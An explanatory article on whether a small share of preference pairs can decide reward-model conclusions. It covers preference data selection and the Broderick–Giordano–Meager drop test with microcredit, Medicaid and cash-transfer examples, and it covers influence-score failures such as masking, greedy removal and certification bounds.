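# Does a Small Share of Preference Pairs Decide the Result? Drop and Flip Tests for Reward Model Data

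## What does it mean for a selection of preference pairs to be stable?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, which should be higher when people would like the response better. Companies that build large language models use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training in which a language model learns to write responses that score well. The reward model itself learns from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that marks which response the labeler preferred. The labeler used to be a paid annotator or a volunteer on a website, but now it is often another language model.

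Preference datasets can contain tens of thousands or even tens of millions of pairs, and many of the labels are wrong or close to arbitrary. So developers usually choose which pairs to keep, remove or relabel before training, which is called preference data selection. Suppose a team trains a reward model on the pairs it kept and concludes that the new model is better than the old one. Would the team have reached the same conclusion if three of those pairs had been missing or had the opposite label?

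Statisticians have studied this problem for regressions. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) gives a fast way to search for a small set of data points whose removal overturns a result. Removing less than 1% of the sample overturned results from several economics papers. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to public leaderboards that rank language models by votes. Those leaderboards turn wins and losses into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula that developers also use to train reward models.

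### One pair and its loss

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, describe the usual construction. A developer takes a language model, adds one layer on top of its last token, and reads off a number r(x, y) for prompt x and response y. Training then adjusts the network to make the following loss small, summed over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

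Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ of the score gap is the probability that the chosen response wins the comparison, so the loss is small when the reward model gives a high probability to the label in the data. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it.

For a prompt that asks for help with a running routine, the reward model might give the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the model's probability for the label is σ(0.8), or about 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. With the label reversed, the same scores give a gap of −0.8, a probability of about 0.31 and a loss of about 1.17.

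With its original label, this pair pulls the gap wider during training with a strength of 1 − 0.69 = 0.31, which is the size of the loss's slope at the current gap. Dropping the pair removes that pull. Flipping the label replaces it with a pull of 0.69 in the other direction, a total change of 1.00, which is the same for every pair. So at the current scores, a flip always disturbs training more than a drop does. The difference is largest for pairs that the model already confidently orders as labeled, because dropping them removes almost no pull.

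### Why developers do not keep everything

People disagree about which response is better. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, cite figures showing that researchers at Anthropic agreed with their crowd workers on about 63% of pairs and OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another on about 73%, where coin tosses would give 50%. They also trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and averaged the result across the ten models. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher even after training on the label that favored the other one.

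In Wu (2026), *Aligning to Illusions*, fifty annotators chose between two responses and then explained their choice. On some trials, the explanation page showed them the response they had rejected instead of the one they had chosen. They did not notice the swap on 91% of 200 such trials. This suggests that many of the choices were weakly held, but it does not mean that 91% of the labels were wrong, because the annotators no longer had the two responses side by side. The same annotators agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

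Some errors also consistently favor one kind of response. Min and colleagues single out length bias, where labelers favor the longer response regardless of quality, and sycophancy bias, where they favor the one that flatters or agrees with the user. People checked 100 HH-RLHF pairs that the team's method had flagged and judged 47 to be mislabeled. The rate in the full dataset is presumably lower, since the sample included only flagged pairs.

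Spam and cost are further reasons to select pairs. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) used votes from the comparison site Arena, which had flagged 10,000 examples as coming from bots or adversarial users. Human labels are expensive, but in the paper's tests, 110,000 pairs with cheaper labels from Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced a worse reward model than 45,000 pairs with human labels. More data doesn't always help, either. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. Models trained on a selected 10% of a popular dataset scored 3 to 8 points higher on a standard chat benchmark than models trained on all of it.

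The selection rules in use differ mostly in what counts as a good pair:

- Filtering by stated strength keeps the pairs on which the annotator reported a clear preference; according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic left out comparisons with the weakest available rating.
- Margin-based selection, as Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, defines it, keeps pairs in which one response is clearly better, typically as measured by a score gap.
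- Uncertainty-based selection, also in Song's survey, looks for pairs on which the current model is unsure.
- Active learning moves the choice forward to before labeling, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats it as the problem of which comparisons to spend a limited annotation budget on.
- Agreement-based selection compares each label with the verdicts of other models; in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which covers tens of millions of pairs, a mismatch sends the pair to a language model for a fresh judgment.
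- Influence-based pruning, the subject of *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025), estimates how much each pair helps or harms the reward model and removes the most harmful ones.
- Relabeling keeps the pair and reverses its label, which Wang and colleagues did for the pairs with the lowest average gaps, with better validation results afterwards.
- Reweighting keeps every pair but lets some count for more; Driss and colleagues learned such weights and reached a loss of 0.578 on held-out science, math and coding pairs, against 0.619 for the best method that kept only top-scoring pairs.

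These rules can select quite different pairs from the same dataset. Margin-based and uncertainty-based selection are nearly opposites, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) favors wide quality gaps, arguing that comparisons between similarly strong answers give a noisier signal. Even within margin-based selection, the choice of scorer matters. Deng and colleagues computed margins once from an external reward model and once from the reward implicit in a DPO-trained language model, and found that the two were only weakly correlated.

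### Two things "stable" can mean

In one sense, a selection of preference pairs is stable if a team would draw the same conclusion from its reward model after removing or reversing a few of the pairs. Drop and flip tests check this.

The other meaning of stable is that the selection procedure would choose the same pairs if it were run again with a different random seed. We call this repeatability. The usual measures are the rank correlation between the scores from two runs, or the Jaccard similarity of the two selected sets, which is the number of pairs in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If two runs each select 100 pairs and share 60 of them, the Jaccard similarity is 60/140, about 0.43.

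Estimates of a training point's value can vary greatly between runs. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) compares rankings of training points across five runs that differed only in their random seed. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out values, which measure the change in performance when one point is absent, and about 0.038 for Shapley values, which average a point's contribution over many subsets. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) changed only the position of two handwritten digits in the training order, and the estimated influence of one of them changed sharply.

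Other scores are more stable, and averaging helps. On one sentence-pair task in *SCARV* (2026), rankings by training loss had a correlation of 0.33 across seeds, which rose to 0.63 when each ranking used the median of five runs. Rankings by a score based on gradients, the slopes of the loss, had a correlation of 0.88 on the same task without averaging. None of these measurements used preference pairs, so they give reason for caution about the scoring methods but don't estimate how stable the scores would be on reward model data.

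Neither kind of stability implies the other. Anthropic's filter on stated strength involves no randomness, so it picks the same pairs every time, yet a conclusion drawn from those pairs could still depend on just three of them. Conversely, if a dataset contains many near-duplicates, a noisy procedure may pick a different copy on each run while the trained reward model hardly changes. *SCARV* makes the related point that a repeatable ranking isn't necessarily the best guide to which data to keep.

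### The parts of a drop test

A test needs a conclusion definite enough to be true or false. It helps to write this conclusion as a quantity φ that is positive as long as the conclusion holds.

| Conclusion | φ |
|---|---|
| Response A scores higher than response B | r(x, A) − r(x, B) |
| The reward model orders at least 70% of held-out pairs correctly | held-out accuracy − 0.70 |
| Reward model 1 is better than reward model 2 | accuracy of model 1 − accuracy of model 2 |

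Whether a selection counts as stable can depend on the choice of φ. Wu reversed random labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models on the altered data. For the smaller of two architectures, the average score gap on test pairs had halved by the time about 16% of the labels were wrong, but accuracy was still above 61% with 30% of them wrong. A team tracking only accuracy would have seen little sign of a problem. Accuracy also changes in jumps, as single held-out pairs go from right to wrong, while the fast method of Broderick and colleagues needs a φ that changes smoothly. A smooth quantity such as the held-out loss can be used instead.

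Each of the N training pairs gets a weight w_n, equal to 1 if we keep the pair and 0 if we drop it, and training minimizes the sum of w_n times the loss on pair n. Driss and colleagues also weight training pairs, but they allow any non-negative weights and look for the ones that improve the model. In a drop test, we allow only 0 and 1 and look for the weights that do the most damage. We write θ(w) for the parameters learned with weights w, and θ(1) for those learned from all the pairs.

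The removal budget is the largest number or share of pairs that the test may remove. With a share α, at most αN of the weights can be zero; call the collection of all such weight vectors W_α. The worst of them is

w* = the w in W_α that makes φ(θ(1)) − φ(θ(w)) largest

and the most influential set consists of the pairs whose weight in w* is zero. This is the definition of Broderick and colleagues, which Huang and colleagues take over for Bradley–Terry rankings, with the difference between two models' scores as φ. If φ(θ(w*)) is below zero, a removal within the budget has overturned the conclusion. One can also turn the problem round and look for the smallest share that suffices.

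A flip test runs the same search but reverses labels instead of removing pairs. For each pair in the set, the loss with the opposite label replaces the loss with the original label in the sum. In *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) posed the problem this way for single predictions of a classifier, and found that reversing under 2% of the training labels was often enough to flip the prediction.

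The drop and flip tests both measure the worst case. A drop test measures how far a conclusion can move when we remove the few pairs whose loss damages it most, rather than the typical few that random resampling leaves out.

Finding w* by trying every possible selection would take far too long. Broderick and colleagues give the example of 400 data points and a budget of four, or 1%. There are about 1.05 billion ways to choose the four, so at one second per analysis the search would take more than 33 years. The search would take far longer for reward models. Min and colleagues trained on 15,000 pairs, a small set by current standards. A budget of three pairs (0.02%) allows about 562 billion choices, which would take over a million years at an optimistic one minute per training run. At a budget of 1%, or 150 pairs, the number of choices has more than 360 digits.

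Practical tests therefore use a shortcut based on influence scores. Each pair's score is a first-order estimate of how φ changes with that pair's weight, and the analyst uses the scores to choose a candidate set of pairs. The analyst then refits the model on the altered data to check whether the conclusion actually changes.

The refit is necessary. Yang and colleagues worked with logistic regression, a much easier setting than a neural network, and retraining still confirmed the predicted reversal in only 51% to 87% of the cases where their algorithm had proposed a set, depending on the task. If the refit overturns the conclusion, that settles the matter, because the analyst has a specific list of pairs and a model trained without them. If the conclusion stands, the analyst has learned only that this candidate set was not enough, and another set within the budget might still overturn it.

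## How does a drop test work on a regression?

A regression describes an outcome, such as a household's profit, as a sum of other variables, each multiplied by a coefficient. Economists often base a conclusion on one of these coefficients. For example, if the coefficient for access to loans is positive, they conclude that access to loans raised profits. The method of Broderick and colleagues fits the regression once, then uses that fit to estimate how much the coefficient would change if any given group of data points were removed.

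As before, φ is a quantity that stays positive as long as the conclusion holds. The test then has five steps:

1. Fit the regression on all N data points and compute φ.
2. For each point n, differentiate φ with respect to the point's weight w_n, with every weight set to 1. This derivative is the point's influence score, ψ_n.
3. Sort the points by score, from the largest down.
4. Add up the largest scores, taking as many as the removal budget allows and stopping early if the scores turn negative. Subtract the total from φ to get its predicted value.
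5. Refit the regression without those points and compute φ again.

Sorting is enough because the prediction is linear:

φ(w) ≈ φ(1) − (sum of ψ_n over the dropped points)

Each dropped point adds its own score to the sum, and that score doesn't depend on which other points are dropped. So under the approximation, the worst set of a given size consists of the points with the largest scores. Computing the scores for a dataset of about 16,500 points takes a fraction of a second. To find the smallest damaging set, an analyst adds scores from the largest down until their total exceeds φ.

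The choice of φ depends on which change in the result would worry the analyst. A positive coefficient θ with standard error SE is conventionally called statistically significant if the range from θ − 1.96 SE to θ + 1.96 SE excludes zero. The standard error measures how much the estimate would vary from one random sample to another.

| Change to look for | φ |
|---|---|
| The effect turns negative | θ |
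| The effect loses its significance | θ − 1.96 SE |
| The effect turns negative and significant | θ + 1.96 SE |

Dropping points changes the standard error as well as the coefficient, so for the last two rows the derivative has to cover both.

### The influence score for least squares

Least squares is the standard way to fit a regression. It picks the coefficients that make the sum of squared residuals as small as possible, where a residual is the gap between an observed outcome and the fitted one. With one explanatory variable x, no intercept, and a weight on each point, the estimate θ(w) is the value of θ that minimizes

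Σ w_n (y_n − θ x_n)²

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to θ is zero, which gives

Σ w_n x_n (y_n − θ(w) x_n) = 0

Now raise the weight of point n very slightly. The sum changes directly, at the rate x_n e_n, where e_n = y_n − θ x_n is the point's residual. It also changes indirectly, because θ moves, and this contributes −(Σ x_m²) times the derivative of θ. The sum has to stay at zero, so the two changes must cancel:

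ψ_n = dθ/dw_n = ( x_n / Σ x_m² ) × e_n

The residual e_n measures how far the point is above or below the fitted line. The factor in front of it measures how much the point can affect the slope, given its position on the x axis and the spread of the other points. A point affects the slope only if both are nonzero. A point far out on the x axis but exactly on the line has a score of zero, and a point at x = 0 has no effect on the slope of a line through the origin, however large its residual.

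With several explanatory variables, the first factor becomes the chosen coefficient's entry in the vector (XᵀX)⁻¹x_n, where X is the table of explanatory variables. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, call it a "leverage-like term", since leverage in the strict sense is a point's influence on its own fitted value. The same differentiation works for any smooth loss and gives −H⁻¹g_n, where g_n is the gradient of the loss on point n and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. If φ is not a single coefficient, the chain rule turns this vector into a score.

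In a randomized trial that simply compares a treatment group with a control group, the first factor is one divided by the size of the treatment group for treated people, and minus one divided by the size of the control group for everyone else. The most influential people are then those whose outcomes are furthest from their own group's average in the direction that supports the conclusion.

### Ten values out of a thousand

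The mean of a list of numbers is the simplest regression, with x = 1 for every point. Each value's influence score is then its distance from the mean, divided by N.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 values with a mean of 0.05. Ten of them equal 6 and none is larger. The conclusion being tested is that the mean is positive, so φ is the mean itself, and each of the ten has a score of (6 − 0.05)/1000 = 0.00595. Dropping all ten is predicted to lower the mean by 0.0595, to about −0.0095.

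The exact answer takes one more line. The thousand values add up to 50 and the ten large ones to 60, so the remaining 990 add up to −10, and their mean is −10/990, or about −0.0101. One percent of the data reverses the sign. (Nine values would have been enough. Eight would not, because they add up to at most 48.)

The small gap between −0.0095 and −0.0101 comes from the denominator. The linear estimate divides by 1,000 even though only 990 values remain, so it is 99% of the true change. For a mean, the estimate is always 1 − α times the true change, where α is the share of points dropped, so the error is negligible at 1% but large at 50%. In a regression with real explanatory variables, Σ x_m² also shrinks as points are dropped, and it can shrink proportionally much faster than the number of points. Broderick and colleagues simulated a regression with 5,000 well-behaved points and found the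 approximation very good when less than about 2.5% of them were removed.

### Signal, noise and the size of the sample

Suppose the other 990 values scatter around their own mean with a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of the whole list is then about 1.16, and the standard error of the mean is 1.16/√1000, or about 0.037. The mean is only 1.4 standard errors above zero, so it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level even before any values are dropped.

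A dataset a hundred times as large with the same make-up has 100,000 values, of which 1,000 equal 6. The standard error is ten times smaller, at 0.0037, and the mean is almost 14 standard errors above zero, which is overwhelming by the usual criterion. Dropping the 1,000 sixes still turns the mean negative, to −0.0101, so the added precision does not make the estimate any more robust to removing 1% of the data.

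Broderick and colleagues explain this with three quantities. The signal Δ is the distance φ has to move before the conclusion fails, here 0.05. The noise σ is the typical size of N times an influence score (its root mean square), which for a mean is just the standard deviation of the data, here 1.16. The shape T is the sum of the dropped scores divided by σ, and it depends on how much of the total influence sits in the most extreme points. The linear estimate predicts a reversal when

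Δ/σ ≤ T

In the example, Δ/σ is 0.043 and T is 0.051, so the sign reverses. The usual standard error is σ/√N, so the estimate fails to reach significance when

Δ/σ ≤ 1.96/√N

The significance test and the drop test compare the same signal-to-noise ratio with different thresholds. As the dataset grows, the significance threshold shrinks, while the drop test's threshold, T, approaches a constant for a fixed removal share. The comparison below uses T = 0.0266, the value Broderick and colleagues give for removing 1% of the data when influence scores follow a normal distribution.

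| Data points | Δ/σ needed for significance | Δ/σ needed to withstand a 1% removal |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.027 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.027 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.027 |

The thresholds for significance and for withstanding the removal of 1% of the data cross at about 5,400 points. In smaller samples of this kind, a significant result will also withstand the removal, according to the linear estimate. In larger samples, removing 1% of the data can reverse some significant results, and the range of such results widens as the sample grows.

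The sensitivity persists as the dataset grows only if the budget is a share of the data. If the analyst may drop only ten points regardless of the dataset's size, the sensitivity fades, because each score shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Ten sixes among 100,000 values add only 0.0006 to the mean.

By the same reasoning, an analyst with enough data can always make an insignificant result significant by dropping 1% of the points, or any other fixed share. An insignificant estimate lies within 1.96 standard errors of zero, which is a very small distance in a large sample. Dropping a fixed share of the data can move the estimate much further than that.

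How much the shape matters is less clear. Broderick and colleagues argue that it varies little among common distributions, so the signal-to-noise ratio matters most. But their figures for a 1% removal range from 0.0022 for the extremely heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution to 0.0266 for the normal, and the theoretical maximum is 0.0995. Outliers don't make a result safer, despite the low value for the Cauchy, because they also inflate the noise, which lowers the signal-to-noise ratio.

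A regression result can be fragile even when the data has no outliers and the model is correct. In the simulation with 5,000 points, the data came from a straight line with normally distributed errors, so the regression's assumptions held. When the errors were large compared with the spread of x, removing less than 1% of the points was enough to reverse the sign of the slope. A better estimator will rarely fix this, since statisticians already choose estimators to keep σ small. Broderick and colleagues conclude that the investigator has to ask a different question or find different data.

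### Published results that broke, and some that held

The most extreme case in the paper is a trial of microcredit (small loans to households that banks don't usually serve) with 16,561 households in Mexico. In the full data, access to loans changed business profit by an estimated −4.55 dollars every two weeks, adjusted for purchasing power. The standard error was 5.88, so the trial found no clear effect. One household had an influence score of 4.95 in absolute value, larger than the estimate itself. The predicted estimate without that household was about 0.40, and refitting the regression gave 0.398.

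If the treatment and control groups were about equally large, a score of that size means the household's profit or loss was roughly 41,000 dollars away from its group's average. Removing the household also lowered the standard error from 5.88 to 3.19, so this one household accounted for some 70% of the estimated variance.

Dropping 15 households, or 0.09% of the sample, produced a statistically significant gain of 7.03 dollars, with a standard error of 2.55. Dropping 14 households chosen to push the estimate the other way produced a significant loss of 10.96 dollars. An analyst could therefore have used more than 99.9% of the same trial's data to report either that microcredit clearly helps or that it clearly harms.

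The trial in Mexico was one of seven such trials, each in a different country. None found a significant effect on profit, so it isn't surprising that dropping a few households could change the sign of the estimate. It took one household in Ethiopia, six in India and 16 in Mongolia, where the sample was much smaller. Reversals that make the estimate significant with the opposite sign are more informative. Dropping less than 1% of the households was enough to do this in India, Mexico and Morocco, while in the Philippines it took 5.2%.

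Broderick and colleagues also tested results with much stronger statistical support. In 2008, Oregon held a lottery for places in Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, and researchers compared the later health of winners and losers. Progresa, a Mexican program, gave cash to poor households in randomly chosen villages. Researchers measured the consumption of those households and of their better-off neighbors, who received nothing. The table gives the number of people or households that the test had to drop to change each result, with the share of the sample in brackets. Refits confirmed every change in the table.

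| Result | Estimate (standard error) | Drop to lose significance | Drop to reverse the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid: rates own health as at least good | 0.133 (0.026) | 162 (0.69%) | 275 (1.18%) |
| Medicaid: days per month without impairment | 1.32 (0.56) | 10 (0.05%) | 73 (0.33%) |
| Cash transfers: poor households, period 9 | 27.9 (5.8) | 146 (1.52%) | 345 (3.58%) |
| Cash transfers: poor households, period 10 | 33.9 (4.5) | 435 (4.14%) | 697 (6.63%) |
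| Cash transfers: better-off neighbors, period 9 | 22.9 (10.0) | 3 (0.08%) | 21 (0.55%) |
| Cash transfers: better-off neighbors, period 10 | 21.5 (9.4) | 3 (0.07%) | 30 (0.70%) |

The effects on poor households were robust to dropping data. The estimate for period 10 lost significance only after the test removed more than 4% of the sample, even though the removed observations were chosen to weaken the result as much as possible.

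The Medicaid result for self-rated health and the cash-transfer result for poor households in period 9 are about equally significant, with estimates around five times their standard errors. But dropping 1.18% of the sample is enough to reverse the Medicaid sign, while reversing the cash-transfer sign takes 3.58%. Part of the reason is sample size. The signal-to-noise ratio is roughly the estimate divided by its standard error and then by √N, so it is lower for the Medicaid result, which is based on about 23,000 people, than for the cash-transfer result, which is based on fewer than 10,000 households.

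The results for the neighbors are fragile even though the original researchers had taken the standard precaution of removing extreme values. They had dropped every household with consumption above 10,000, all of which were among the better-off. Trimming protects against a few very wrong entries, but it doesn't strengthen a weak signal, and removing three of the remaining households still changed whether the effect was significant.

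This also happens outside economics. Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick (2023), in *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?*, applied the method to a comparison of gene activity in healthy and diseased cells. Dropping less than 1% of the cells changed the result for thousands of genes, and dropping a single cell was enough for hundreds of them.

### What a refit proves

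The linear estimate did well in these regressions. The paper's tables list 81 predicted changes across microcredit profits, Medicaid and cash transfers, and refits produced 75 of them. The six failures all concerned significance, and every predicted change of sign occurred.

The straight-line approximation did much worse in a more complicated model. Broderick and colleagues combined the seven microcredit trials in a Bayesian hierarchical model, whose estimates include how much the effect of microcredit differs between countries. They looked for the 0.5% of households whose removal would reduce that variation the most. The logarithm of one measure of the variation was −2.3 with all the data and was predicted to fall to −4.1. When they refitted the model without those households, it rose to −0.15. On the original scale, the measure was already close to zero, its lower limit, where a straight-line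 extrapolation is least reliable.

A bad prediction doesn't undermine a successful refit, however. The set that the analyst tried is one of the removals that the budget permits, so

worst possible change ≥ change found in the refit

This inequality is exact for any sample size, and it would hold even if the analyst had picked the 15 Mexican households by guessing.

A conclusion that survives a refit isn't proven stable, because there is no matching inequality in the other direction. Broderick and colleagues prove that the error of the linear estimate is at most a constant times α, and that the change itself is at most a constant times √α, so the error bound shrinks faster as removals get smaller. But they don't expect the constants to be useful in practice, and the theorem may apply only to removals of less than a single data point. Sometimes, according to the linear estimate, no removal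 of any size would change the result. They write that it is sensible to read this as meaning that no *small* removal would, since removing most of the data could change almost anything.

Sorted scores can miss even a small set of points whose removal changes the result. Huang, Burt and colleagues built regressions with one explanatory variable and an intercept in which dropping less than 1% of the points reversed the sign, but the sorted scores failed to reveal it. One cause is masking, where one influential point hides the effect of another. For least squares, slower algorithms aim to find a lower bound on the size of the smallest set whose removal changes the result, which a proof of stability would need.

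The figures for results that held up therefore need more careful reading than the figures for results that broke. The refit without 697 poor households proves that dropping 6.63% of the sample is enough to reverse the effect of the cash transfers in period 10. Dropping 6% might also be enough, because the scores could have missed a smaller set that reverses the effect.

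## When does the test miss fragile results, and what does fragility show?

When sorted influence scores miss a small set of points that could overturn the conclusion, the test drops or flips the wrong points before refitting, and the conclusion doesn't change. In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang and colleagues show how this happens in simulations and real datasets, most of which have a single explanatory variable.

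### A single far-off point

In one simulation, 1,000 points scatter around a line with slope −1, and one extra point sits at x = y = 1,000,000. The fitted line passes almost exactly through the extra point, so the slope is about +1 with that point and about −1 without it. When only one point can be dropped, ranking the points by score selects an ordinary point instead of the extra one. The predicted slope without that ordinary point is 0.999, and refitting also gives 0.999.

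Both parts of the far-off point's influence score, the residual and the position factor, are tiny. The line passes within 0.002 of the far-off point, so there is hardly any residual. The position factor is small because the point's own x value dominates the sum of squares in the denominator. For least squares, the exact fall in the coefficient when point n goes is

ψ_n / (1 − h_n)

where h_n is the point's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far its fitted value moves when its own outcome moves by one unit. With leverage near zero, the score is nearly exact. With leverage near one, it can be almost any factor too small. Huang and colleagues moved the extra point outwards and recorded both numbers (the leverage column follows from the other two):

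| x and y of the extra point | Leverage | Influence score | Actual change in slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.172 | 0.190 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.164 | 1.85 |
| 10,000 | 0.99999 | 0.00002 | 2.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999999999 | 0.000000002 | 2.03 |

At 100 and at 10,000, the extra point still has the highest score in the dataset. The prediction is badly wrong, but the test selects the right point and the refit reveals the reversal. At 1,000,000, an ordinary point scores higher, so the test selects the wrong point and the refit misses the reversal.

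A milder case occurred in measurements of about 130 saltmarsh sparrows. Dropping one bird changed the regression coefficient for head length from −0.69 to 0.40. The influence scores identified the right bird but predicted that dropping it would give a coefficient of −0.40, so an analyst who skipped the refit would have called the sign robust.

### Clumps and thin data

Dividing by 1 − h_n corrects the score of a lone point but helps much less when influential points come in groups. Another simulation has 1,000 points near x = 0 and ten near x = 25. The slope within each group is −1, but the ten points sit higher, so a line fitted to all the data has a slope between 0.5 and 0.6. Dropping the ten gives a slope of −0.99. Selecting ten points by sorted score picked only eight of them, plus two ordinary points, and the slope after the refit was still positive, at 0.28.

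This is masking, and a small example shows how strong it can be. Suppose a regression through the origin includes two identical points at x = y = 1,000. The squared x values of all the other points add up to 1,000, and those points alone would give a slope of −1. With both identical points included, the slope is 0.999. Dropping either one lowers it by only 0.001, because the other keeps the slope near 1. The two separate effects add up to 0.002, but dropping both points lowers the slope by 2.0. Huang and colleagues prove that as such a pair moves further out, the sum of the separate effects tends to zero, whatever the joint effect is.

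Masking also causes errors when the rest of the data carries little information about the slope. In another design, 1,000 points have almost the same x value, with a standard deviation of about 0.03, and their outcomes are pure noise. Ten more points lie near x = −1. The thousand points contribute about 1 to the total spread in x, measured as the sum of squared distances from the average, and the ten contribute about 10. Statisticians call bulk data like this poorly conditioned, because tiny changes in it can change the slope a lot. Dropping the ten points removes less than 1% of the data but about 90% of the spread, while the influence scores assume that the spread stays the same. The actual slope falls from between 7 and 9 to about −1. Making the removal proposed by the sorted scores instead leaves it at 5.4.

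Real data can have the same structure. Huang and colleagues regressed the activity of one gene on another in 65,539 mouse brain cells. The explanatory gene read zero in 99.5% of them, so the slope depends heavily on the remaining 330 or so. Dropping 172 cells moves the slope from 0.536 to −0.003. Dropping the 656 cells chosen by sorted scores, the most allowed, only lowers it to 0.355. In a sample of 340 home sales from Ames, Iowa, the price rose by 208 dollars per square foot of pool. Without three of the homes, it fell by 7 dollars per square foot. Dropping a different three, chosen by sorted scores, still left a rise of 40 dollars.

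The overlooked points in these examples had extreme leverage and would have stood out in a scatter plot or a plot of leverage against residuals. Huang and colleagues recommend making these plots alongside any drop test.

### Better searches and what they cost

The cheapest repair keeps the gradients from the original fit and updates the Hessian. If g_n is the gradient of the loss on point n and H(w) is the Hessian of the data that remains, the one-step Newton estimate is

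θ(w) ≈ θ(1) + H(w)⁻¹ × (sum of g_n over the dropped points)

A Newton step moves to the minimum of a quadratic approximation to the loss. Squared loss is already quadratic, so for least squares the step gives the exact refit for any dropped set that the analyst names in advance. Finding the set is harder because H(w) depends on all the dropped points together. Each point no longer has a fixed score, so the analyst can no longer find the set by sorting scores.

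One compromise is to apply the Newton correction to each point separately and add up the results. For least squares, this means dividing by 1 − h_n, which gives the same result as a second remedy, calculating the exact effect of removing each point alone. In other models the two methods differ, and exact removal requires one refit per point, while the Newton correction requires none. Both methods still add up separate effects, so masking remains.

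Greedy removal deals with masking more directly. The analyst drops the one point whose removal changes the result most, refits, recomputes every effect, and repeats until the budget runs out or the conclusion no longer holds. Ten points in a tight clump each have a leverage of roughly a tenth. As points are dropped from the clump, the leverage of the remaining points rises, and the last one has a leverage close to one and a large effect of its own. In the simulation with ten points near x = 25, greedy removal found exactly those ten. Kuschnig, Zens and Crespo Cuaresma proposed the version with exact single-point effects in 2021.

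Huang and colleagues also tried two optimization methods designed for least squares. One is NetApprox, from *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions* (Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022). The other, from *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Freund and Hopkins, 2023), searches with the commercial solver Gurobi and works better with a "warm start" from a solution that allows fractional removals. The table below shows the number of misses after a refit across the three simulations and three real datasets described above. The running times are for a separate simulated regression with 75,000 points and 50 explanatory variables.

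| Method | Misses out of 6 | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted influence scores | 5 | 0.03 seconds |
| Sorted exact single-point effects | 4 | 0.05 seconds |
| Greedy, with influence scores | 1 | 63 seconds |
| Greedy, with exact effects | 0 | 76 seconds |
| NetApprox | 1 | 60 minutes |
| Gurobi | 5 | 4 minutes |
| Gurobi with warm start | 2 | over an hour with only 10 variables |

We can infer little about ordinary data from the miss rates, because Huang and colleagues chose these six datasets to display failures. They also describe two ecological datasets in which every method succeeded. The ranking of the methods is still informative. Greedy removal with exact effects was the only method that never missed, and they recommend it when there is enough compute to run it.

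The greedy search can also reverse some of the results that looked sturdy under sorted scores with fewer removals. For the Mexican cash transfers, sorting by score reversed the effect in period 10 by removing 697 poor households. Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025) ran the greedy search on a slightly different version of the same data in *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* and needed to remove only 555, or 5.4% of the sample.

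Greedy removal with exact effects is impractical for a model that is slow to train. With the 15,000 preference pairs that Min and colleagues used and a budget of 150 removals, it would need about 2.2 million training runs. Using influence scores instead would reduce this to 150 runs, which is feasible for a small model, but that version missed the far-off point.

Hu and colleagues take on a harder task in *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024). Huang and colleagues describe the aim as recovering the exact set of a given size that changes the result most. They also say the paper splits masking into amplification and cancellation, two ways in which a group's joint effect can differ from the sum of its members' effects. A drop test doesn't need the exact set, because if dropping two points out of 10,000 can overturn a finding, a search that finds three points that do so gives the analyst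 nearly the same warning.

### Proving that no small set exists

Greedy removal can still miss fragile results. Huang and colleagues built a case with ten points packed extremely tightly on a line and all the others at exactly x = 0, and greedy removal failed to find the ten. But they could not find a realistic dataset in which greedy removal with exact effects missed a set smaller than 1% of the data.

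Greedy search can fail on realistic data when the sets to be removed are larger. Moitra and Rohatgi used data on 506 census tracts around Boston and regressed house values on the share of land zoned for large lots, controlling for the crime rate. The greedy search removed 90% of the tracts before the zoning effect vanished, while their own method needed to remove only 27%. Those were all the tracts with any large-lot zoning, so without them the zoning variable is zero everywhere and its effect is undefined. Moitra and Rohatgi count that as overturning the conclusion, though one could fairly object that removing every tract with the feature under study would ruin any analysis.

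These searches give only upper bounds on the size of the smallest damaging set. Certifying a result requires lower bounds, which Freund and Hopkins call crucial. Moitra and Rohatgi compute both. If the effect of interest is set to zero and the coefficients of all the other variables are fixed, the condition that these coefficients fit the remaining data is linear in the weights on the data points, so a linear program can find the least total weight to remove. They get an upper bound by trying many values of the other coefficients. For the lower bound, they divide the space of possible coefficients into regions so small that most residuals barely change within each, and solve a linear program for every region. The weights can be fractions, but allowing fractions can only reduce the total that must be removed, so the lower bound also holds for removing whole points.

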